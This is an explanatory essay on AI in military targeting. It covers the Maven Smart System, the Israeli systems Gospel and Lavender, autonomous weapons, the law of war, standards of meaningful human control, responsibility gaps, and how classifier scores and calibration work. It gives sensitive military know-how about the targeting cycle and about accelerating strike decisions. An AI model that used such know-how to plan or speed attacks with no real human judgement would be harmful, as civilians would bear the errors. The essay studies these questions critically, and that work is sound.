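# Human judgement and control over AI targeting decisions in war

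## How targets are chosen and where AI takes part

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Armed forces have used computers for this for decades, for instance to predict the effect of a bomb or to shoot down incoming missiles. In the past ten years several have added artificial intelligence (AI), mostly neural networks, which search sensor data for possible targets, rank them and, in some weapons, trigger the attack. Commanders are still legally responsible for the attacks they order. The dispute over military AI is largely about whether they can know and decide enough to bear that responsibility. Campaigners and many states call this standard "meaningful human control".

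AI appeals to armed forces because drones and satellites record far more than analysts can watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that figure in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026). It also cites Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017, who recalls that before such tools people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

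Project Maven produced the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, which the data company Palantir builds. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each potential target, and a separate algorithm proposes and ranks the units that could strike it. Since late 2024, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have also answered analysts' questions and looked for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used for this. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven had about 50,000 users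 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

The reported gains from Maven are large. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures all measure output. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, and none of these accounts gives the share of Maven's detections that were wrong. CSIS also gives no error rates to support its claim that Maven can speed up decisions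 "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

### The targeting cycle

NATO forces organise targeting as a cycle of six phases, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff teach US officers much the same phases. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises, spoke with more than fifty practitioners and set out the cycle in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018). In practice the phases overlap and staff move back and forth between them. For NATO, a target can be an area, a structure, an object, a person or a group of people.

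The targeting cycle starts with an aim. In a NATO operation, the alliance's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and sets limits on the campaign. The joint force commander turns this guidance into military tasks. AI plays only a small part at this stage. Language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action, but people set the objectives.

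Most of the labour and most of the AI go into the second phase, target development. Analysts study a whole enemy system, such as an oil refinery, to learn which parts matter, which can take months. They then vet each candidate by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the site still has the function recorded in its file. Next they validate it by assessing whether an attack would serve the commander's aim, whether it would be lawful, and who else it might harm. The air, land, sea and special forces nominate targets for a joint list, and staff rank them. Ekelhof writes that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so a tool for analysts can influence a strike long before anyone handles a weapon.

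Image-recognition models now search the images first, and analysts review the labels. Adding a language model lets Maven also list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes comparable Israeli systems. Gospel suggests buildings and infrastructure as targets, and Lavender gives individual people a risk score. Targets still need vetting. Out-of-date intelligence is the most likely cause of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war.

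For each target on the list, staff then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Conventional software has helped with both for years. Maven also compares the available aircraft or other strike assets by time to target, distance and fuel. The civilian-harm figure is "an estimation—not a certainty", in Ekelhof's words, and the commander still has to weigh it against the expected military gain to decide whether the attack is acceptable. Staff review the legality of each target during validation and again before it enters the final list.

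The commander is responsible for approving targets. In a deliberate operation, a targeting board meets, with legal and political advisers and representatives of each service, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each target before assigning it to a unit. In Maven, the request moves up the chain of command on screen. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope the system will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per target. A board of the kind Ekelhof describes could not keep up, so reaching that rate would require either a much less thorough review or one that staff have largely finished beforehand.

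The unit that receives the target plans the mission in detail, repeats many of the earlier checks and then works through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In Maven, a user can order the strike on the same screen that showed the detection. How much a person can still do after launch depends on the weapon. Some munitions can keep pursuing a vehicle the operator chose even after the radio link fails, and a few select the target themselves.

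In the last phase, staff assess whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful. Aerial cameras can confirm that a bomb hit the right coordinates, but staff may learn of harm to civilians only when somebody inspects the site on the ground. According to Klare, Maven can now review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistaken report can therefore affect the next round of strikes before anyone has visited the site.

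### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven, Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the weapon's sensors trigger an attack when something matches a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and a landmine meets the definition.

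An officer who uses decision support considers a particular target and can refuse it, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The ICRC therefore argues that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. Wood and colleagues worry that decision support lets people offload the moral and legal work of choosing targets. With weapons that have limited autonomy, they worry mainly about reliability.

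Some analysts want to abandon the boundary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That fits a system that runs from detection to attack without a pause, but it fits less well where an officer has the time and information to reject a nominated target. The quality of that review is therefore central to the debate.

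Writers also describe the person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security, matches these descriptions to the Pentagon's official categories.

- In the loop: the weapon attacks only a target, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The Altius drone from the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final call on each attack.
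- On the loop: the weapon can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Warships use the Phalanx gun in this way against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.
- Out of the loop: nobody intervenes after launch. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars in this manner since the early 1990s.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how forces use a weapon as much as the weapon itself. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop" because it can carry out the entire mission alone, but forces reportedly use it with a person in the loop. Policy, as well as engineering, keeps the person in that role.

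Most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships, generally where there are no civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor. The ICRC sees these limits loosening. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without an operator.

### Three rules of the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to both kinds of system. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in the arguments over AI. States wrote these rules into Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the substance of the rules also binds them as customary law.

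- Distinction (Article 48, with Articles 51 and 52): attackers must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian.
- Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)): nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty gives no ratio.
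- Precautions in attack (Article 57): those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

Applying these rules takes more than recognising an object. A good image may be enough to identify a radar station, which is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only through its use or intended use, which may not show in any image. A person's status can also change in the moments before a strike, for example when a soldier surrenders. The ICRC concludes that the rules presuppose human judgement in context and that people cannot delegate this judgement to a machine. It advocates a new treaty on autonomous weapons, but the practical difficulty it describes exists whether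 or not one supports the treaty.

### What a neural network is

Early decision-support software followed rules that experts had written by hand. A neural network is instead a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there may be millions or billions. The network takes in an image as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple operation and passes them on. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "military vehicle".

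Training sets the parameters. Developers start with arbitrary values, run labelled examples through the network and measure how far its scores are from the correct labels. They then calculate which way a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, adjust each one slightly in that direction, and repeat the process many times. The network learns to recognise objects such as tanks from these examples, not from a written description, so the number and variety of examples matter a great deal.

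The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace trained the image recognition in its Cheongeom anti-tank missile on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would last between 3.7 and 9.25 hours if played as video, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon. Running time is a rough measure of the data's variety, since developers probably picked the frames with care, but so small a collection may still cover too few kinds of weather, terrain and civilian vehicle.

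Training on new examples changes a model's parameters and therefore its scores. The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in 90-day rounds of building, testing and feedback. Probasco reports that during this work soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and the developers revised it. Such revisions are sensible, but an officer who has learned from experience when to trust the yellow boxes may be relying on experience with an earlier version. This raises the question of whether a person can exercise judgement over a choice that a machine makes by probability and may make differently after an update.

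## What human judgement over a strike requires

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted to show that putting a person in the loop does little to ensure such control. Its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) describes somebody who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information. That person launches every attack without deciding anything about it. People on both sides of the debate accept the example but disagree about what the person would need in order to be in control.

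### The competing standards

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists three things Article 36 originally asked for. Those who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aim of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome.

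Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later expanded this into four elements in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They ask for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting; timely human action and the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard. They apply these elements to each attack, at the lowest level of command where someone has to make a legal judgement. A general's approval of a campaign is therefore not enough, and a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new order. They concede that the law does not fix how long a single attack can last or how far apart its targets can be.

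The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed a stricter standard in 2014. It requires a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of suspending the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly anyone in war has ever met this standard, because soldiers have lacked a complete view of the target area since at least the catapult and cannot recall a rock once it is thrown.

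Horowitz and Scharre start instead from weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet they count this as control, because the pilot understands the missile and the situation and judges whether to fire. They derive three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
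2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

None of the three requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven wanted a standard that engineers could design for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they base it on theories of moral responsibility and set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

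Tracking means that the system responds both to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. The condition covers what would happen if things were different, as well as what does happen. Suppose a commander would not strike if children were present. The system must register children if they are there, not register them if they are absent, and change its behaviour accordingly. Good results alone do not prove tracking. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a network learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It sorted those pictures correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not rule out probabilistic systems, but they expect someone to set a reliability threshold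 that suits the purpose.

Tracing means that people can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) specifies that this person must understand what the system can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, an officer who cannot stop a weapon in flight may still be responsible for launching it without proper checks.

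For the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, the mistake is to look for one formula that fits every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, adapt a scale of five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- Level 1: a person selects the targets and starts any attack.
- Level 2: software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
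- Level 3: software selects the targets, and a person has to approve before the attack.
- Level 4: software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
- Level 5: software selects and attacks targets within the mission set at activation, and nobody intervenes afterwards.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions, depending on the mission, the place and how the system works. Level 3 could be enough for fixed targets that people have already chosen during planning, and level 4 for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making all make a weapon harder to predict, so they are reasons for more human control. The longer version of their proposal, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, rules out level 5 entirely.

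This scheme would be demanding in practice. Software that puts forward one target at a time for approval is at level 3, so using it against targets of opportunity in a city would fall below the default. The radar-hunting Harpy is at level 5. Horowitz and Scharre consider a definition impractical if it excludes weapons that armed forces already use without controversy.

A 2012 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as current policy. The phrase sets no minimum, so its strictness depends on who decides what is appropriate. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, reports in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control", sometimes because it took "control" to mean something like manual control. DiNapoli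 proposes that the Pentagon adopt a looser version of that standard, under which control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. The directive applies only to weapon systems, but his version would also cover software that nominates targets.

### Four tests

The standards differ more in strictness than in content, and four tests cover most of what they have in common.

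- Knowledge: does someone know enough about this target, its surroundings and the system's weaknesses to judge whether the attack is lawful and justified?
- Time: can that person examine the information before the attack, while it is still current?
- Power to refuse: can the person reject the target, or delay the attack until someone finds out more?
- A traceable responsible person: can others identify someone who understood the system, made the decision and has to answer for it?

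An arrangement needs to pass all four tests. The person at the fire button can refuse to press it but has no information to base a refusal on. The crew of a ship's missile-defence gun has no time to consider each shot, so it has to exercise judgement earlier, when it decides that only hostile missiles are likely to approach that fast and switches the gun on. Several people can also share the work. One may verify the target and another release the weapon, and Horowitz and Scharre hold each responsible for their own part. An officer with 72 seconds per target could therefore still make a real decision if colleagues had already checked the target and the officer knew what they had checked.

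The sharpest disagreement is over the power to refuse after launch. Roff and Moyes want timely intervention to be possible, though they allow another system to intervene. DiNapoli thinks that such a requirement is too narrow and conflicts with what states already do. The case for treating the launch decision as sufficient weakens the longer a weapon is active. An artillery shell lands within a minute or two, and the situation it was fired into will usually still hold. The Harpy NG can stay up for as long as nine hours, according to a source that Jensen (2020) cites in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. In that time a military convoy can leave and an ambulance can take its place.

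### The argument from probability

The critics' main argument concerns the knowledge test. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Human judgement over an attack concerns a particular target: this lorry, on this road, now, with these people near it.
2. A network's score concerns a class of things. At best, a score of 0.9 means that about 90 per cent of the detections with that score are military vehicles. It does not reveal whether this lorry belongs to the other 10 per cent.
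3. If the system changes after testing, even the 90 per cent may no longer hold, and the officer may have no new figure to replace it.
4. Therefore an officer who approves a strike because of the score approves a policy, such as "attack whatever scores 0.9", and not an attack.

If an officer approves strikes on 100 lorries, each with a score of 0.9 from a well-calibrated system, the officer should expect about ten mistakes but cannot tell which strikes they are. The only reason the officer can give for striking any one lorry applies equally to the other 99.

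The second premise is true, but it applies to most evidence in war. An officer faces the same problem with an informant who is right nine times out of ten, or an analyst who recognises a vehicle from its outline. The important question is whether the officer can learn more about this particular lorry. The score may omit evidence such as video of a family loading furniture into the lorry.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example of how a person can catch a software error. Security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, a guard checks the footage and sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same recognition software were part of an autonomous weapon, the error could lead directly to an attack that nobody could stop. Users might not be able to prevent this by restricting where they deployed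 the weapon, because they would not know what kinds of mistake to expect.

So the conclusion holds when the score is the only evidence, or when the officer has no time to look at anything else. Whether this happens with a decision-support system depends on how the headquarters works. With autonomous weapons it follows from the design, because the commander approves a target profile, an area and a period before knowing which objects the weapon will find. The third premise applies less widely, because an armed force can stop a model from changing while it is in use, although the conditions around it may still change.

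Militaries already govern the use of force through policies, such as rules of engagement or the decision to let a ship's gun fire at every incoming missile. The problem with approving a policy, according to Roff and Moyes, is that the law expects commanders to take precautions for each attack. If everything a weapon does over a wide area and many hours counts as a single attack, human judgement is reduced to a general authorisation. But they also accept that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects. The dispute is therefore about how many strikes one decision can cover, over how large an area and for how long.

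### Are shells and missiles any different?

One objection is that soldiers have always used weapons with uncertain effects, so a one-in-ten chance of error should matter no more when it comes from a network. Gunners measure the scatter of their shells by the circular error probable, the radius around the aiming point within which half the rounds land. If that radius is 50 metres and the scatter follows a bell curve equally in all directions, about 94 per cent of rounds land within 100 metres of the aiming point and 99.8 per cent within 150. People still accept that the gunner decided on the attack, despite this uncertainty.

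Critics reply that the shells scatter around a point that a person chose. The gunner can draw a circle around that point, find out who is inside it and decide whether the risk is acceptable. A classifier's error, by contrast, changes what the weapon attacks. A weapon searching a square 20 kilometres on each side could mistake a civilian lorry for its target anywhere in those 400 square kilometres. To judge the risk, the commander would need to know which civilian objects in that area resemble the target in the features the network uses. These may be features that no person would think of, as in the example of the wolves in the snow.

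This is a good reply, but it only partly separates old weapons from new ones. Homing missiles have long been able to lock on to the wrong object after launch. People also choose the wrong targets when no classifier is involved, and the strike on the school in Minab probably began with out-of-date intelligence. Old and new weapons differ largely in degree. A pilot normally fires a homing missile at one particular aircraft, and the missile searches a small space for a short time. Roff and Moyes argue that, in general, commanders can predict less when the weapon is less reliable and transparent, the surroundings are more complex, the area is wider and the time is longer. A commander may therefore have a better idea of what will happen when a weapon looks for ships in an empty stretch of sea than when artillery shells a town.

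With decision-support software, the officer still chooses the point of aim, but only after the software has picked it out from thousands of others. If the officer then checks the target independently, they can catch a classifier's error. Otherwise, the bomb may land exactly where the officer intended and still hit something they would never have chosen had they known what it was.

### The responsibility gap

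*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. When a machine learns, its makers and operators can no longer fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them for what it does. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that the programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon could not foresee its choices, the commander did not make those choices, and punishing a machine is pointless. Since a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

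Horowitz and Scharre cite a similar early case. In 2003, during the first phase of the Iraq war, the US Patriot air-defence system wrongly attacked two coalition aircraft and killed the pilots. After a malfunction like this, the people who built, tested and deployed the system can all say that they did not choose the target.

The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied to the critics in 2013 that someone is still responsible when humans lose control over a particular engagement, because people program the weapon and decide to use it. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers is as liable as one who uses any other indiscriminate weapon. States also remain liable for what their armed forces do, and a claim against a state does not generally require proof that an individual intended the harm.

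Roff and Moyes partly agree. If lawyers treat the weapon as a tool, they can apply the existing rules to the person who ordered its use. Command responsibility is harder to apply if they treat it like a soldier. Commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control, but a machine cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal agent.

Schmitt's reply is strongest where a commander was plainly careless or malicious, and weaker where everyone behaved more or less reasonably and civilians died anyway. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that a criminal conviction requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Commanders, operators, programmers and weapons reviewers can each argue that they played a limited part in a complex system whose behaviour they could not predict. Roff and Moyes add that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals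 for recklessness during hostilities, though that looks like the natural charge in such cases.

In each of the 100 lorry strikes, the officer meant to hit a military vehicle and had a 90 per cent chance of being right, so hitting a civilian lorry looks like an honest mistake. But assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target across all 100 strikes is 1 minus 0.9 to the power of 100, or more than 99.99 per cent. The officer can be practically certain that some of the lorries hit will be civilian without knowing that any particular one is. Prosecutors who examine the strikes separately may therefore never find the knowledge they need to prove.

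Honest mistakes with ordinary weapons also go unpunished, so an unpunished death does not by itself show that AI has created a new gap in responsibility. Critics have to show that AI increases the number of deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Their best argument is that AI divides each decision among more people, some of whom finished their work years before the strike.

A related danger is that the blame falls on whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. DiNapoli gives the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, charging the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Safety investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen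 steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody who developed or installed it faced any known consequences.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would object to such an outcome. They argue that it is unfair to blame people who lacked the knowledge and capacity to act differently, and that courts may find it hard to do so. An armed force therefore cannot pass the fourth test simply by writing an officer's name on a form, because that officer also needs to pass the other three.

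Some lawyers would rely less on individual guilt. Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes as a system of state responsibility for harm that no individual intended. This could give victims a remedy even when no one could be prosecuted. It would do less to make individual officers careful, unless the state in turn put pressure on them.

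### The dignity objection

Some people would oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit the wrong target and a named officer answered for every launch, because they think it wrong in itself for a machine to decide who dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini state this objection in terms of human dignity, arguing that people under attack from a machine cannot appeal to a shared humanity because there is no human on the other side. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) also emphasises that humans can identify with one another, and records that Brazil, Chile and Mexico invoked "humanity and human dignity" in a joint call for new rules in 2021.

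The objection has considerable political support. Hale (2026), in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped*, reports that António Guterres called the weapons "morally repugnant" and wants only humans to make life-and-death decisions. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog in December, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The distinction between people and objects matters here because objects, such as radars, have no dignity to violate. Article 36 (2024) likewise wants to prohibit systems that target people directly and to regulate the rest.

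One thing the victim may lose when no human judges a strike is the chance of mercy. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants in many situations where a decent soldier might choose not to. Wood and Rebera observe that a system can correctly identify a lawful target and still miss a morally important reason to hold fire. They doubt that anyone could write down all such reasons in advance or train a system to recognise them.

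Critics of the objection point out that much of modern war already offers no such chance. People under an artillery barrage cannot appeal to the gunners, who may be many kilometres away and never see them. Human soldiers also kill out of fear, hatred or revenge, and it is unclear why being killed by them is more dignified. And if machines made fewer mistakes, insisting on human decisions would mean accepting more civilian deaths in order to respect the people at risk. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, advised in 2019 against resting the case against them on dignity alone.

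Supporters can answer that someone did decide to shell that place and could have refused, but someone also decided to activate the autonomous weapon. Whether this amounts to a decision about the people it kills is the same question as in the argument from probability, so the dignity objection is less independent of that argument than it first appears. The remaining part of the objection is the conviction that it matters morally whether a human being chose a particular person's death, even if the outcome is identical. Better accuracy cannot refute that conviction, but it does mean that acting on it would lose more lives, and people who put saving lives first will reject it for that reason.

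The objection is weaker against decision-support systems, where an officer makes the final choice. But an officer who approves a name on a list after a few seconds has hardly considered that person's humanity either.

### Does the law require human control?

All four tests assume that an attack requires human judgement. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, argues that the law of war does not require it. On Jensen's reading, the rules on precautions require someone or something to complete an analysis before an attack, and autonomous systems may one day do this as well as people or better. The question would then be whether a weapon selects and attacks its targets lawfully, regardless of how much humans control it. Jensen adds that states' views differ too widely for anyone to say that they have already agreed on a prohibition. The British government has similarly argued that critics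 have produced no clear evidence that existing law is inadequate.

The ICRC takes the opposite view, as Jensen acknowledges. It applies the same view to decision-support systems, which it says must enable people to make these judgements themselves. Roff and Moyes rely on the wording of Article 57, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 1977 its drafters can only have meant human beings. Roff and Moyes also fear that a duty simply to comply with the law would offer little protection, because states could stretch terms such as "attack" to fit whatever the technology allowed.

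Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two positions that people often confuse. Some treat meaningful human control as a design principle that helps armed forces obey the existing rules. Others treat it as an additional rule, under which a weapon without such control would be illegal even if it met every other requirement. Jensen's argument seriously challenges the second position but is much weaker against the first.

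Jensen's approach also works better for some rules than for others. Testers can check whether a system distinguishes radars from water towers, because each object is one or the other. Proportionality is harder to test because the treaty sets no ratio. Experienced commanders may disagree about the same strike, so testers have no agreed correct answers to measure a machine against. They could compare its answers with commanders' answers, but then human judgement would still be the standard.

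Even if lawful results were all that mattered, somebody would have to decide beforehand that a particular system was likely to produce them in a particular place. That person would not need to approve every target, but would need to know how often the system is wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and whether its test figures still apply where it will be used.

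## How a neural network turns sensor data into a target score

A network produces a label such as "military truck, 0.77" by comparing how well each of the labels its developers gave it fits the image, so the score is not a direct measurement. How far an officer can rely on it depends on the image, the examples the network learned from, and whether anyone has checked such scores against real results.

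### From image to score

The process begins with a sensor that produces a grid of numbers. An ordinary camera records light, and a thermal camera records heat. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud.

Software then has to find and identify the objects in the grid. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the task into detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which assigns each one a type. Many current detectors do both with a single network that draws a box around each possible target and scores the labels for it.

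The early layers of the network typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a row of wheels. This produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the image. The list had between 384 and 2,048 numbers in the ship-recognition networks tested in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026). The final layer combines the features into one raw output, or logit, for each label. Raw outputs can be positive or negative and of any size.

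The softmax function turns the raw outputs into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For a label *i* with raw output $z_i$, the score is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose that a network with three labels looks at a lorry:

| Label | Raw output | *e* to that power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.77 |
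| Civilian truck | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.17 |
| Bus | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 |

The third column adds up to 26.22, and dividing each entry by that total gives the scores. Some detectors instead score each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 1.

The last step is to apply the threshold, which marks this lorry as a target if it is set at 0.7 but not at 0.8. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the real targets but also produces more false positives. An armed force can therefore lengthen or shorten its target list by changing one setting, without retraining the network. How many of the listed targets are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

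### The same image gives the same score

Most image classifiers do not use randomness when they score an image. As long as the parameters stay fixed, the calculation above gives 0.77 for that image every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Running the same image through the network again therefore provides no independent check on the first result. The next frame of video may well get a different score, but only because the lorry has moved or the light has changed. People often call these systems probabilistic because they interpret the score as the chance that the label is right.

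Developers can deliberately add randomness to a network. Awais and colleagues ran each ship image through their networks ten times, switching off a different random part of the final layers each time. Large variation in the scores might reveal a type of ship the network had never seen. In most of their tests, the variation was no better than chance at revealing this, which they attributed to randomising only a small part of each network.

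Unlike networks that score sensor data, language models often sample their output. They calculate softmax scores for the possible next words, or pieces of words, and choose one at random in proportion to the scores. The same question can therefore produce different answers, unless the operator sets the model always to take the highest-scoring word. Maven combines both kinds of model, so one officer may receive both kinds of output. If an analyst asks a language model twice to rank the same radar sites and the order changes, the cause may be sampling rather than new intelligence.

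### Calibration

An officer can read 0.77 as a probability only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 77 per cent of the detections with that score are correct. To find out, testers run the network on images whose correct labels they know. They sort the detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that was right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

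$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the total number of detections, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that the network got right, and conf is their average score. An example with 200 detections:

| Detections in bin | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
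| 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.055, so the scores differ from the results by 5.5 percentage points on average. This network is overconfident. Its scores imply 167 correct detections, but it made 156.

A network can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the lorries in a test are military, a network that gives every lorry a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its output does not distinguish the military lorries from the rest.

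Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, measured calibration on a standard American set of radar images of ten vehicle types, most of them military. They trained three networks on images from one viewing angle and tested them on images from two others. The networks' expected calibration errors (ECEs) were about 0.011, 0.034 and 0.183. The worst network had near-perfect results on the images used for training and validation, but it correctly identified only 76 per cent of the test vehicles, down from 93 per cent one round of training earlier. Developers without labels for the test images would have had no warning of the drop.

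In one bin, even the best network's scores differed from its results by 66 percentage points. At most 1.6 per cent of the images can have been in that bin, since otherwise the average difference would have been higher, but an officer who received one of those images would have had a badly misleading score.

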